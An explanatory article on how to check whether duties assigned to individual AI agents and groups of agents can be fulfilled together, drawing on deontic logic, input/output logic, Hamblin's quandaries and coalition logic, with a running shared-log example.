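# Checking whether norms assigned to groups of AI agents can be jointly satisfied

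## What it means for several agents' duties to be satisfiable together

A multi-agent system consists of several agents (programs, robots, sometimes people) that share an environment and make their own choices in it. Designers and legislators regulate such systems with norms, which are rules that make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted for a stated agent or group. Duties are jointly satisfiable when at least one joint action of all the agents fulfils every one of them. Norms written one at a time may impose duties that do not meet this condition, even if each duty looks reasonable and whoever has it can carry it out. In a finite system, a computer can search for a joint action that fulfils every duty once somebody has written down the duties, the agents' options and the results of those options.

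The problem belongs to both deontic logic and the study of artificial social systems. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) note in *Deontic Logic* that the first deontic logics excluded conflicts between norms, which made them poor tools for studying rulebooks that contain such conflicts. The study of artificial social systems is a branch of computer science that aimed to write something like traffic laws for robots.

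### Norms, bearers and joint actions

Researchers disagree about what a formal description of a norm should contain. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues surveyed methods for finding conflicts and identified three recurring parts: the kind of norm (obligation, prohibition or permission), the behaviour or state of affairs it regulates, and the addressee, which may be an agent, a role or a group. A duty's bearer is its addressee, and its content is what it requires. A prohibition also counts as a duty, since a ban on writing is a duty not to write.

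Permissions mostly do not affect the result of the test. Santos and colleagues describe an older criterion, the impossibility-of-joint-compliance test, which turns each norm into a statement that its addressee has complied and then checks whether these statements can all be true. For example, "obligatory p" becomes "p is done". A permission yields no such statement, because an agent that never uses a permission has not violated it.

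A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, including a single agent, the empty set, and the set of all agents. A joint action consists of one action for each agent in a set, all chosen at the same time.

Suppose two agents, a and b, keep a shared log with one write slot per round. In each round, each agent chooses to write or wait. If exactly one writes, the log is updated. If both write, they corrupt it, and if both wait, it goes stale. The rulebook contains three duties: a must write, b must write, and the group {a, b} must keep the log uncorrupted.

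| a | b | The log | Duties fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes | writes | corrupted | a writes; b writes |
| writes | waits | updated | a writes; log uncorrupted |
| waits | writes | updated | b writes; log uncorrupted |
| waits | waits | stale | log uncorrupted |

The four rows are all the joint actions there are. None of them fulfils all three duties, so the duties are not jointly satisfiable.

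The duty to keep the log uncorrupted belongs to the pair. Whether a duty belongs to the group or to each member matters for a looser rule such as "a and b shall update the log by writing". If this is a duty of each member, both have to write, and they corrupt the log. If it is a duty of the group, the pair fulfils it whenever exactly one of them writes, so the duty does not by itself oblige a to write. Many formal languages for norms do not clearly separate these two readings. In the survey by Santos and colleagues, a norm addressed to an organisation applies to the agents that play roles in it, but this does not determine whether all of them must act or only enough of them.

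Some philosophers doubt that the duties of several agents combine at all. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, argues that "ought" applies to things that somebody can decide about, and that no single agent can choose a compound act involving several people. On his view, "a ought to write" and "b ought to write" therefore do not imply "a and b ought both to write", though the same inference might hold for two duties of one person. The argument has some force against using group duties as guidance, because b, deciding alone, can choose only its own part of a row in the table, although the designer of both programs can often choose the whole row. It has much less force against the test for joint satisfiability, which checks only whether some row fulfils all the separate duties, and so needs no combined duty and no one to choose it.

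### Why checking pairs is not enough

If any one of the three duties is dropped, the other two can be satisfied together. Without the duty to prevent corruption, both agents can write. If b has no duty to write, a can write while b waits, and if a has no duty to write, b can write while a waits. A checker that compares norms two at a time would therefore pass this rulebook.

Most methods nonetheless compare norms two at a time. Every detection method in the survey by Santos and colleagues handles only conflicts between two norms. More recently, *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) sorts conflicts into three kinds, all defined for a pair of norms: the two norms regulate equivalent behaviours, one behaviour entails the other, or the behaviours merely overlap.

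*A Platform for Detection and Resolution of Conflicts Among Multiple Norms* (Silvestre, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a checker that can find conflicts among more than two norms. In its example, one agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. The agent can obey any two of these rules but not all three. The checker tests pairs, then triples, and so on up to the whole set. To save work, it first sorts norms into bins by context, by the entity they govern and by the action they regulate, and it compares only norms in the same bin. The log duties have three different bearers (a, b and the pair), so they would land in three bins. As described, the checker would therefore miss the conflict among them, even though it tests sets larger than pairs.

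Checking all triples of duties is not enough either. Suppose the log has two write slots and there is a third agent, c, so that it now takes three writes to corrupt the log. Each agent has a duty to write, and the group has a duty to keep the log uncorrupted. Any three of these four duties can be satisfied together, but all four cannot. With k agents and k − 1 slots, the same construction gives k + 1 duties that conflict only when all of them are included. Checking subsets up to any fixed size can therefore miss a conflict, so the full set has to be checked. If it is unsatisfiable, checking smaller subsets can then help identify which duties are responsible.

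### Consistency, satisfiability and effectiveness

"Can these duties be met?" may mean at least three things, and the answers come apart.

One meaning is logical consistency, which requires that the contents of the duties could all be true together. The philosopher G. H. von Wright required rational norm-makers to intend their norms to be followable. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2018) explains that von Wright defined a set of obligations as followable when their contents are logically consistent. The log duties meet this standard because "a writes", "b writes" and "the log is uncorrupted" do not contradict one another. They conflict only because of a fact about the log that none of them mentions. Santos and colleagues would classify this as an indirect conflict, which a checker can detect only if it has information about the application domain.

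A definition by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, which McConnell quotes, is lenient for a similar reason. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In a world where the log has two slots, a and b can obey all three duties. McConnell objects that this is little comfort to those who live in the actual world. A defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and also tell the court about his perjury is not helped by the fact that clients never lie in some other world, and a designer with one write slot is not helped by the fact that the log has two in some other world.

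Joint satisfiability is stricter than consistency. It requires a joint action that is available to the agents and whose actual results fulfil all the duties, and the log duties fail this test. The consistency check would also detect the conflict if the designer added the missing fact ("if a writes and b writes, the log is corrupted") to the list of sentences. A checker that works from an incomplete description of the system can therefore report that a set of duties is harmless when it is not.

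A coalition is effective for a result if its members have a joint action that brings the result about whatever the other agents do. Coalition logic, treated later, makes this exact. A duty can be satisfiable even if the agent who holds it is not effective for the required result. If we replace the three duties with the single duty that a ought to see to it that the log is updated, this duty is satisfiable, since a can write while b waits, or wait while b writes. But a cannot guarantee the result, because if a writes, b may also write and corrupt the log, and if a waits, b may also wait and leave it stale. The pair {a, b} is therefore effective for an updated log, although neither agent is effective alone.

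Conversely, every bearer can be effective for its own duty even though the duties are not jointly satisfiable, as with the original three duties. Agent a can write no matter what b does, and b can write no matter what a does. The pair can keep the log uncorrupted, since one of them can wait. The duties conflict because a and b, each a bearer in its own right, also make up the third bearer, and the pair can keep its duty only if one of them breaks its own.

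All the duties can be fulfilled together if no agent belongs to two bearers, each bearer has one duty, and every combination of the agents' individual choices is possible. The third condition is the independence of agents. Payette states it as the requirement that agents' choices never eliminate what other agents are effective for. Under these conditions, each bearer can take the action that guarantees its own result, and all of them can do so at once.

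This seems at odds with McConnell's cases, in which each of two people can do what he or she ought to do, but they cannot both do it. Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the only shop in town has one left. The bearers do not overlap, but "can" here is weaker than effectiveness. Sally can buy the doll if Frank does not get there first, so she is not effective for having it, just as a is not effective for an updated log. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is therefore ambiguous between these two senses of "can". A designer who controls both agents may be content with joint satisfiability, because she can tell b to wait. If b belongs to another company, it is hard to justify holding a responsible for the update unless a can secure it alone.

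### Duties that can be met may still be broken

Whether duties are jointly satisfiable depends on the duties and the system they apply to, not on whether the agents comply. Suppose the designer repairs the rulebook so that a must write and b must wait. These duties are jointly satisfiable, but b may still write, by choice or by mistake. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) includes agents' ability to decide whether to follow the norms in its definition of a normative multi-agent system. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) gives an example of disobedience that need not involve a decision, in which a message fails to arrive.

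Their work starts where the satisfiability test leaves off. Ågotnes and colleagues study which agents' compliance is necessary or sufficient for a set of norms to achieve its purpose, and what proportion of the agents has to comply. With the repaired rulebook, b's compliance alone is enough to keep the log uncorrupted. For an updated log the compliance of both is enough and that of either one is not. (If both disobey, a waits and b writes, and the log is updated anyway.)

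Whether agents comply also affects which duties exist. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a case in which John owes Peter $1,000. John ought to pay, and if he pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. They report the logician David Makinson's view that Peter has no duty to write a receipt merely because John has a duty to pay; that duty arises when John pays. A checker that derived each agent's duties on the assumption that all the others comply would list duties that nobody has yet.

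If duties cannot be satisfied together, at least one will be breached however willing the agents are. Under the original rulebook, a and b may both write, each exactly as instructed. Only the group has then broken a duty, so a monitor that checks the agents one by one will find no offender. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an enforcement architecture that assesses the type of disobedience before selecting a response, and treats some violations as signals that the rules need reform. A breach that the rulebook made unavoidable seems a strong candidate for that treatment, but recognising it requires running the satisfiability test.

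### Robots, traffic laws and a changing population

The work on artificial social systems assumed that agents would obey social laws and concentrated on designing those laws. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind projects such as one at Stanford that planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one programmer control every robot was unrealistic, and leaving the robots to negotiate each encounter could overwhelm them. A social law is a compromise between these extremes. It restricts what each robot may do, for example by requiring it to keep to the right of the path. Every programmer obeys the law and may assume that the others do too.

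A good law has to leave the robots able to do their jobs. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that forbidding all movement would prevent collisions but would also keep every robot from reaching its goal. They proved that a law sending every robot along one fixed winding route through a grid prevents collisions and still gets each robot to its goal, though sometimes by a very long detour. They also point out that any law requires certain abilities of those it governs. To follow a rule against dropping litter in public places, for example, people must be able to recognise litter and public places.

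They expected the set of agents to change over time, and wanted robots to come and go without anyone reprogramming the rest. This makes duties harder to check, because a table of joint actions covers only one particular set of agents. Suppose c joins a and b, with the same choice between writing and waiting, and there is still only one slot. The table now has eight rows. Before c arrived, the pair {a, b} could guarantee an updated log by having a write and b wait. Now c may write as well and corrupt it. A duty of the pair to update the log is still satisfiable, because c may also wait, but the pair is no longer effective for it.

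## Consistency conditions on sets of norms

Deontic logicians usually test a rulebook by the form of its duties, without a table of joint actions. They write Oφ for "it is obligatory that φ" and ask which such formulas can be true together. In standard deontic logic, the simplest and best-known system, every situation has a set of ideal alternatives, and Oφ is true when φ holds in all of them. This set is never empty, which gives the deontic axiom:

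Oφ → ¬O¬φ

If something is obligatory, its opposite is not. "Forbidden" means "obligatory not to", so the axiom implies that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

### One operator for each bearer

The axiom does not specify which agent bears an obligation. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) gives each agent its own obligation operator, written ⊗, with its own set of ideal alternatives, so the axiom applies to each agent separately. The paper first appeared in the DEON 2020/21 conference proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021).

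In the shared log example, a must write, b must write, and the pair must keep the log uncorrupted. No joint action fulfils all three duties. Van Berkel and Lyon have operators only for single agents, but even if we added one for the pair, these duties would satisfy the axiom, because it compares a bearer's duties only with other duties of the same bearer. Agents a and b each have a duty to write and no duty not to write, and the pair has only one duty. The axiom would even allow a rulebook under which a must get the log updated and b must keep it from being updated.

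Alternatively, we can leave out the bearers and use a single operator, writing the duties as O(a writes), O(b writes) and O(the log is uncorrupted). No two of these duties conflict, so they are consistent with the axiom until we add a rule for combining them.

### Agglomeration and deontic explosion

That rule is agglomeration, which derives O(φ ∧ ψ) from Oφ and Oψ. It is valid in standard deontic logic because if φ and ψ each hold in all the ideal alternatives, so does φ ∧ ψ. For the log, it gives O(a writes and b writes). A second rule, inheritance, says that if φ makes ψ inevitable, then Oφ implies Oψ. Two writes inevitably corrupt the log, so we get O(the log is corrupted), which by the axiom contradicts O(the log is uncorrupted). Agglomeration therefore lets the axiom expose conflicts among any number of duties, not only between pairs, which is the limit of most of the conflict checkers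 described earlier.

But agglomeration causes trouble when we reason about a rulebook that contains a conflict. Suppose we drop the axiom, so that Oφ and O¬φ can both hold. Agglomeration then gives O(φ ∧ ¬φ). In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so inheritance gives Oψ for every ψ. The conflict over the log would then imply that a ought to delete the log, and also that a ought not to. This result is called deontic explosion, and Wright derives it in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*. In *How to Act?*, Peterson (2020) considers it essential that artificial agents avoid deontic explosion, since otherwise any conflict would allow them to do anything.

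When each bearer has its own operator, a's duties never agglomerate with b's, so an explosion in one bearer's duties can't spread to the other's. But for the same reason, the conflict over the log goes undetected.

We could give up agglomeration instead, but then we lose inferences that seem good. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and Smith ought not to fight. Intuitively, Smith ought to perform alternative service, but we can derive this only by combining the two duties.

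A compromise is to agglomerate only duties whose contents are consistent with each other. Wright lists this among the repairs that avoid explosion, but explosion still follows if inheritance is unrestricted. From Oφ, inheritance gives O(φ ∨ ψ) for any ψ. The contents of O(φ ∨ ψ) and O¬φ are consistent with each other (unless ψ implies φ), so we may combine them, and together they give Oψ. We derived Smith's duty to perform alternative service by the same steps. Two other repairs on Wright's list do block this derivation. One agglomerates duties only when it is permissible to fulfil them together, and the other applies inheritance only to duties whose contents are permissible.

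### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Another way to exclude impossible duties is to require that "ought" implies "can". Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten versions of this principle from the philosophical literature and express them in STIT logic, a logic of agency based on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". In their notation, ◇φ means that φ can still come true at the present moment, and [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ, so i's choice guarantees φ whatever the others do. In the table, ⊗ stands for the duties of agent i, and the examples use the log with a as the agent.

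| Ought implies | Formula | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ⊗φ → ¬⊗¬φ | a must write and must also not write |
| actual possibility | ⊗φ → ◇φ | a must ensure that both agents write and the log stays uncorrupted |
| ability | ⊗φ → ◇[i]φ | a must get the log updated |
| ability and opportunity | ⊗φ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | the above, and any duty to bring about the inevitable |
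| control | ⊗φ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | the above, and a duty of a to keep the log uncorrupted |
| violability | ⊗φ → ◇¬φ | a must either write or not write |
| refrainability | ⊗φ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | a must either write or not write |
| opportunity | ⊗φ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | any duty to do the impossible or the inevitable |
| that one normatively can | ⊗φ → ⊗◇φ | nothing |
| that one is normatively able | ⊗φ → ⊗◇[i]φ | a must get the log updated, if a could not guarantee this even in ideal circumstances |

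The first five rows run from weakest to strongest. Van Berkel and Lyon describe an "endorsement principle", under which anyone who accepts one reading must also accept the readings it entails. For example, accepting ability requires accepting actual and logical possibility. They show that normative ability is independent of all three.

The control reading is probably too strong for most designers. Agent a can keep the log uncorrupted by waiting, so this seems a reasonable duty to give a. But the control reading rules out this duty because a cannot guarantee that the log becomes corrupted, since b may wait.

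Violability and refrainability are equivalent in this logic, although they are meant to differ because refraining is something the agent does. If φ fails in some outcome, the choice by which agent i reaches that outcome does not guarantee φ, so in making that choice i refrains from seeing to it that φ.

The readings that require duties to be violable also face a technical problem. The operator ⊗, like O, makes every logical truth obligatory, and nobody can violate a logical truth. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore apply these readings only to duties that can already be violated, and concede that this may look ad hoc. The restriction also makes the violability reading trivial, since it then requires only that violable duties be violable.

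The logical possibility reading excludes contradictory duties of one agent. The actual possibility reading also excludes duties that the facts prevent one agent from fulfilling together, since an agent with a duty to do A and a duty to do B has a duty to do both (agglomeration). Neither reading excludes conflicts between the duties of different agents.

Ability rules out conflicts between different agents' duties if we also assume that agents are independent, as van Berkel and Lyon do. Agglomeration combines each agent's duties into a single duty, and Ability requires that the agent can guarantee fulfilling it. If agents are independent and each can guarantee a result, they can all do so at once. So a cannot have a duty to bring about φ while b has a duty to bring about ¬φ. Sally and Frank don't have conflicting duties on this reading either, because neither can guarantee getting the last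 doll.

The original log duties satisfy all ten readings but still conflict. They satisfy even the control reading, because each bearer is effective for what its duty requires and can also guarantee the opposite: a and b can each wait, and the pair can corrupt the log. Independence does not rule out the conflict, because the pair overlaps with the other two bearers. Handling such conflicts requires a logic with operators for groups, which a later section covers.

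### Von Wright's contradictions and Hamblin's quandaries

Von Wright's followability test also covers permissions, as Payette explains. Each permission must be consistent with the obligations taken together, but two permissions need not be consistent with each other. A rulebook containing "a must write" and "a may wait" therefore fails if a cannot do both. The legislator has made a mistake, but the rulebook would still pass the test for joint satisfiability because a can comply by writing.

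The philosopher C. L. Hamblin analyzed the consistency of norms in terms of situations instead of sentences. His model treats time as a branching tree and represents each norm as the set of steps it makes illegal. An agent is in a quandary when every step open to it is illegal. A set of norms has "total quandary freeness" if it never leads to a quandary, and "strategic quandary freeness" if agents can avoid one only by following a particular sequence of steps.

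Suppose, for example, that somebody must update the log in every round, that no agent may write in two consecutive rounds, and that agent b is offline in round 2. If b writes in round 1, agent a can write in round 2 and they can keep taking turns, but if a writes in round 1, nobody can legally update the log in round 2. The code therefore has strategic but not total quandary freeness. It also passes von Wright's test, because some schedule satisfies all the rules. But agent a can lead the pair into a quandary without breaking any rule, and only Hamblin's model shows this.

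Hamblin, however, has no language for norms. He merges them all into one set of illegal steps, so his model does not show which norms caused a quandary. Payette tries to combine the two accounts in a version of STIT logic where the symbol V means "there is a violation". He distinguishes six kinds of quandary, according to who faces them and how often, but proves that five of them are equivalent. He attributes this to V, which does not indicate who committed the violation. His final definition counts a code as inconsistent if, in every model where it stays in force, some reachable point offers only next states that contain a violation. A designer can use this definition to find out that a violation can become unavoidable, but when the norms apply to several agents, the designer also needs to know whose duties to change.

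### Norms that are neither true nor false

Many philosophers hold that norms have no truth value. The order "a, write!" tells agent a to do something and does not describe anything, though a statement about the order, such as "under these rules, a has a duty to write", can be true or false. If these philosophers are right, two norms can never be inconsistent in the ordinary sense, and we have to test something else.

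Input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, works out what a set of norms requires given the facts. It treats each norm as a pair (condition, requirement). In the simplest version, we take a set of facts as input and find every norm whose condition follows from them. The output is the requirements of those norms, together with their logical consequences. These are ordinary sentences, so we can check whether they are consistent.

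The difficulty is to decide which facts to feed in. Suppose the rulebook says that a must write if the queue is full, and that a must not write if the disk is hot. Pigozzi and van der Torre go through several possible definitions of a coherent set of norms:

- The output must be consistent when we assume no facts. This is very weak, since neither rule applies. It would even pass a rulebook that required a both to write and not to write when the queue is full.
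- The output must be consistent for every possible set of facts. This may be too strict, because it includes situations that arise only through misfortune or wrongdoing.
- The output must be consistent for each condition that the rulebook mentions. The two rules pass, because each condition taken alone triggers only one of them.
- The output must be consistent for every consistent combination of those conditions. Now the two rules fail, because the queue may be full while the disk is hot.

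The last of the four definitions seems best, although it will raise a false alarm if the hardware prevents the disk from getting hot while the queue is full.

Even this definition misses some impossible norms, such as "if a has written in this round, a must not write in this round". Once a has written, the output is "a does not write in this round", which is consistent by itself but which a can no longer satisfy. Requiring the output to be consistent with the input would rule this out, but it would also make the rulebook incoherent whenever a norm is violated, because the output would still contain what the norm required, which contradicts the input. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the example of Adam's fall, which under this requirement would show that something was wrong with God's commands.

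A more flexible check tests whether the output is consistent with a separate set of constraints. Like the plain consistency test, it detects the conflict over the log only if somebody supplies the fact that two writes corrupt it. Pigozzi and van der Torre leave open which inputs and constraints would make this check a good general definition of coherence.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Some norms apply only after somebody has violated another norm. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty norms, and Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds several in the EU's law on artificial intelligence, including one that places the new duty on a different party from the violator. Article 36(4) covers notified bodies, which are organisations that assess whether high-risk AI systems conform to the law, and notifying authorities, which are the public bodies that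 designate them. If an authority concludes that a notified body no longer meets its requirements or is failing in its obligations, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

We can write this case in the four-sentence form that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm made famous, leaving aside what the authority believes:

1. The body ought to meet the requirements.
2. If the body meets them, the authority ought not to restrict its designation.
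3. If the body does not meet them, the authority ought to restrict its designation (or suspend or withdraw it).
4. The body does not meet them.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But it is hard to write them in standard deontic logic without losing one of these properties. If we put all of sentence 2 inside the obligation operator, then sentences 1 and 2 imply that the authority ought not to restrict the designation, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. I adapted the second sentence from a pattern that Lawniczak uses for similar articles.

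 For one of them, Lawniczak acknowledges that "need not" may be a better reading than "ought not", and then nothing clashes.)

Giving each party its own operator removes the clash. The duty to meet the requirements belongs to the body, so we cannot combine it with a duty of the authority, and we can conclude only that the authority ought to restrict the designation. This agrees with Makinson's view, in the example of John's debt and Peter's receipt, that one party's duties should not depend on assuming that the other complies. Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that the underlying problem remains, because the same puzzle arises even without several agents. For example, there ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

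Lawniczak reports that a logic with a special operator for conditional obligations handled selected contrary-to-duty norms from the Act without difficulty. Adding agents to the logic was harder. Contrary-to-duty norms were a problem for the more flexible of two extensions, which allowed duties for specific subsets of agents.

A set of norms cannot stay satisfiable as a whole after somebody has violated one of them, because nobody can undo the violation. We could ignore every norm that has already been violated and test the rest, but Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that this would also excuse a norm that is impossible to fulfil from the moment it applies, such as one that tells agent a not to write once it has written. It therefore seems best to test both whether each norm can be fulfilled when it first applies and whether the duties that remain after a violation can be jointly satisfied.

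The second test can find faults that don't appear while everyone complies. Suppose a must write and b must wait, and another rule requires each of them to write a repair entry in the round after the log is corrupted. The rules can all be followed until b writes out of turn and corrupts the log. Both agents must then write in the next round, but there is still only one slot, so their repair duties conflict.

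Payette suggests that a quandary may not be a flaw in the code if an agent got into it through its own bad decisions. This is reasonable for a code with one subject, but less so when one agent's violations create duties for others. Suppose a country has only one notified body, that body's failures are so serious that the authority must withdraw its designation, and another law requires the authority to keep at least one body designated. The authority is then in a quandary although it has done nothing wrong.

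### Tolerating conflicts or removing them

Some philosophers and logicians think that conflicts between norms are real and common, and that a logic of norms should handle them. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the example of SWIFT, the international money transfer system. US anti-terror law required SWIFT to disclose customer information that European law required it to keep confidential. They also note that nearly any two conditional norms will conflict in some conceivable situation, so a legislator could hardly rule out every conflict in advance. Peterson similarly argues that nobody can list all such situations beforehand, using the example of a self-driving car at a red light. A police officer directs the car to turn right, but a pedestrian whom the officer has not seen steps into its path.

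Others reply that norms exist to direct behaviour, and that two norms cannot do this if nobody can fulfil both. On this view at most one of them is a real duty, and we have to find out which. Wright defends a version of this position for law, based on Kant's claim that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright thinks this claim is false as a description of actual law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid stopping in front of military bases, and then a local agency may put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright instead reads Kant as demanding that the law the state actually enforces be consistent, so somebody with authority has to resolve the conflict.

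Wright's main complaint about tolerant logics is that they leave conflicts unresolved. Suppose one statute requires punishment for anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. In a tolerant logic, it follows that the court must punish and must not punish, but nothing absurd follows from that. The court still has to decide what to do. It could make an exception to the first statute for minors or to the second for intentional killing, or it could decide which statute takes priority. Peterson, whose own logic is tolerant, concedes much of this. He accepts that his logic prevents explosion but does not determine what the agent should do, and that somebody outside the system has to intervene.

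The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Wright also needs a logic that can represent a conflict without exploding, because a conflict must be represented before it can be resolved. More recent work tries to make such logics more informative. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, Van Berkel and Straßer (2025) define a calculus that represents conflicts as attacks between arguments and covers contrary-to-duty norms, dilemmas, and conflicts between general and more specific norms. The two sides still disagree about whether agents may keep acting under a rulebook that contains an unresolved conflict.

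For several agents, I think Wright has the better case.

The log example has three largest sets of jointly satisfiable duties, each leaving out one duty. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all three sets require, namely that at least two duties be fulfilled. This rules out both agents waiting, but it allows both to write and corrupt the log. A credulous reasoner picks one set and follows it, which is what Wright recommends for law. But if a and b each pick for themselves, a may drop b's duty to write while b drops a's. Both then write, each expecting the other to wait, and they corrupt the log that both had chosen to protect. Priorities based on the content of the norms would not help, because nothing in the rulebook favours one agent over the other, so somebody has to choose one set for both agents, even if the choice is arbitrary.

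## Coalition logic as a test of joint satisfiability

In the log example, each bearer can fulfil its own duty, but the duties conflict because agents a and b also make up the third bearer. Detecting such conflicts systematically requires a formal account of what both single agents and groups can do.

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, proposed coalition logic. Its basic formula, [C]φ, is true in a state if coalition C can ensure there that φ is true in the next state. The brackets therefore express ability, unlike in the STIT notation used earlier, where [i]φ meant that agent i actually sees to it that φ, and ◇[i]φ meant that i can do so. Coalition logic has no operator for obligation, so we test duties by asking whether the agents are able to fulfil them.

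### Games and effectivity

Pauly attaches a strategic game form to every state of a system. A game form consists of a finite set N of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and an outcome function that assigns a next state to every joint action of N. It is a game without the players' preferences.

In the shared log example, N is {a, b} and each agent can write or wait. We name the four outcomes with two digits, the first for a and the second for b, where 1 means the agent wrote and 0 means it waited. The log is corrupted in outcome 11, updated in 10 and 01, and stale in 00.

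A coalition C is effective for a set X of outcomes if C has a joint action that keeps the outcome in X whatever the remaining agents do. An effectivity function assigns to each coalition all the sets for which it is effective. We only need to write down the minimal sets, because a coalition that can keep the outcome in a set can also keep it in any superset.

| Coalition | Smallest sets it is effective for |
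|---|---|
| ∅ | {11, 10, 01, 00} |
| {a} | {11, 10} by writing; {01, 00} by waiting |
| {b} | {11, 01} by writing; {10, 00} by waiting |
| {a, b} | {11}, {10}, {01} and {00} |

The log is updated in the set {10, 01}. Neither of a's smallest sets fits inside it, so [a] (updated) is false, and [b] (updated) is false for the same reason. The pair can bring about 10 or 01, so [{a, b}] (updated) is true. Agent a alone can prevent a corrupted log by waiting, or a stale log by writing. The empty coalition has no choices, so [∅]φ means that φ will be true in the next state whatever anyone does.

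The order of choices matters in this definition. Whatever b does, a has some action that leads to an updated log, since it can wait if b writes and write if b waits. Game theorists call this weaker power β-effectivity, and they call the power that coalition logic describes α-effectivity. β-effectivity would be enough for a to fulfil a duty to update the log if a could see b's choice before making its own, but it is not enough when both choose at the same time.

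We also can't work out a group's powers from the powers of its members. For example, one door might open only if two guards turn their keys together, while a second door is welded shut. With either door, the only thing each guard can guarantee alone is that it stays closed. Together, they can open the first door but not the second. A checker given only what each guard can ensure alone therefore couldn't determine whether the pair could fulfil a duty to open the door.

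Finally, [{a, b}] (updated) is true because suitable joint actions exist, but there are two, so someone still has to choose one.

### The axioms

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) lists four axioms for coalition logic. The table gives them in Pauly's notation, along with outcome monotonicity, which the logic also needs.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | [C]⊤ | Every coalition can ensure what is true anyway |
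| No contradiction | ¬[C]⊥ | No coalition can ensure a contradiction |
| Superadditivity | ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D] (φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common | Separate coalitions can combine their powers |
| Grand coalition | ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ | If φ is possible at all, all the agents together can bring it about |
| Outcome monotonicity | [C] (φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ | A coalition that can ensure two things at once can ensure either of them |

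We also add ordinary propositional logic and a rule that lets us replace any formula with an equivalent one. Pauly proved that coalition logic has a complete set of axioms, so every formula true in all such games can be derived from them.

Outcome monotonicity does not follow from Wang's list. In one counterexample, a is effective only for {11, 10} and the set of all four outcomes, b and the empty coalition are effective only for the set of all four, and the pair is effective for every non-empty set. The other four axioms all hold, yet a can ensure that a writes and cannot ensure that somebody writes, even though somebody writes whenever a does. A program that used only the printed list would fail to derive some abilities that agents have. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) treats monotonicity as a derivable rule of its own version of coalition logic.

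The axioms also depend on assumptions about the system. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three and develops a weaker logic that does without them:

- Every coalition always has an available joint action ("seriality"). Without this, the truth axiom can fail.
- Agents are independent, as defined earlier. Superadditivity depends on this.
- A joint action of all the agents has exactly one outcome ("determinism"). If writing to the log sometimes failed at random, an update would be possible, but the agents couldn't guarantee it, and the grand coalition axiom would fail.

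A modeller can restore determinism by treating chance as one more agent, called Nature. But the set of all agents then includes Nature, so a test of what all the agents can do together will count good luck as cooperation. The designer should instead test what the agents other than Nature can guarantee.

We can also start from a list of powers and ask whether any system could have them. An effectivity function is "playable" if it satisfies conditions that match the five axioms. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini describe Pauly's representation theorem as the basis of the connection between coalition logic and games. As *Beyond Ability* (2026) states the theorem, the playable functions are exactly those that arise from strategic game forms. So if a designer's list of powers is playable, some choice of actions and outcomes produces it. An extra condition is needed when there are infinitely many states,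 but according to the 2011 paper on epistemic coalition logic, it holds automatically when the number of states is finite.

### Testing a rulebook

Suppose a rulebook contains duties with contents φ1, …, φk, all due in the next state. The duties are jointly satisfiable exactly when

[N] (φ1 ∧ … ∧ φk)

is true in the current state. When the coalition is N, there are no other agents left to interfere, so the formula is true if and only if some joint action of all the agents leads to a state in which every duty is fulfilled. Coalition logic describes states, not actions, so the model has to record in each outcome what the agents did. The two-digit names do this for the log.

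The conjunction has to be inside the scope of [N]. For the original log duties, [N] (a writes), [N] (b writes) and [N] (the log is uncorrupted) are all true, because each duty can be fulfilled on its own. The duties are fulfilled in the outcomes {11, 10}, {11, 01} and {10, 01, 00} respectively. No outcome is in all three sets, so [N] applied to the conjunction of the duties is false.

We can also derive the conflict from the axioms without listing the outcomes:

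1. Two writes corrupt the log whatever anyone intends, so [∅] (if a writes and b writes, the log is corrupted).
2. Suppose the duties were jointly satisfiable, so that [N] (a writes ∧ b writes ∧ the log is uncorrupted).
3. The coalitions ∅ and N have no members in common, so by superadditivity N can ensure both contents at once. Together they are contradictory, which gives [N]⊥.
4. By the no contradiction axiom, [N]⊥ is false. So the duties are not jointly satisfiable.

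The derivation relies on the same fact about the log as a consistency check does. Coalition logic has the advantage of including such facts in the model, because the outcome function must specify what happens when both agents write.

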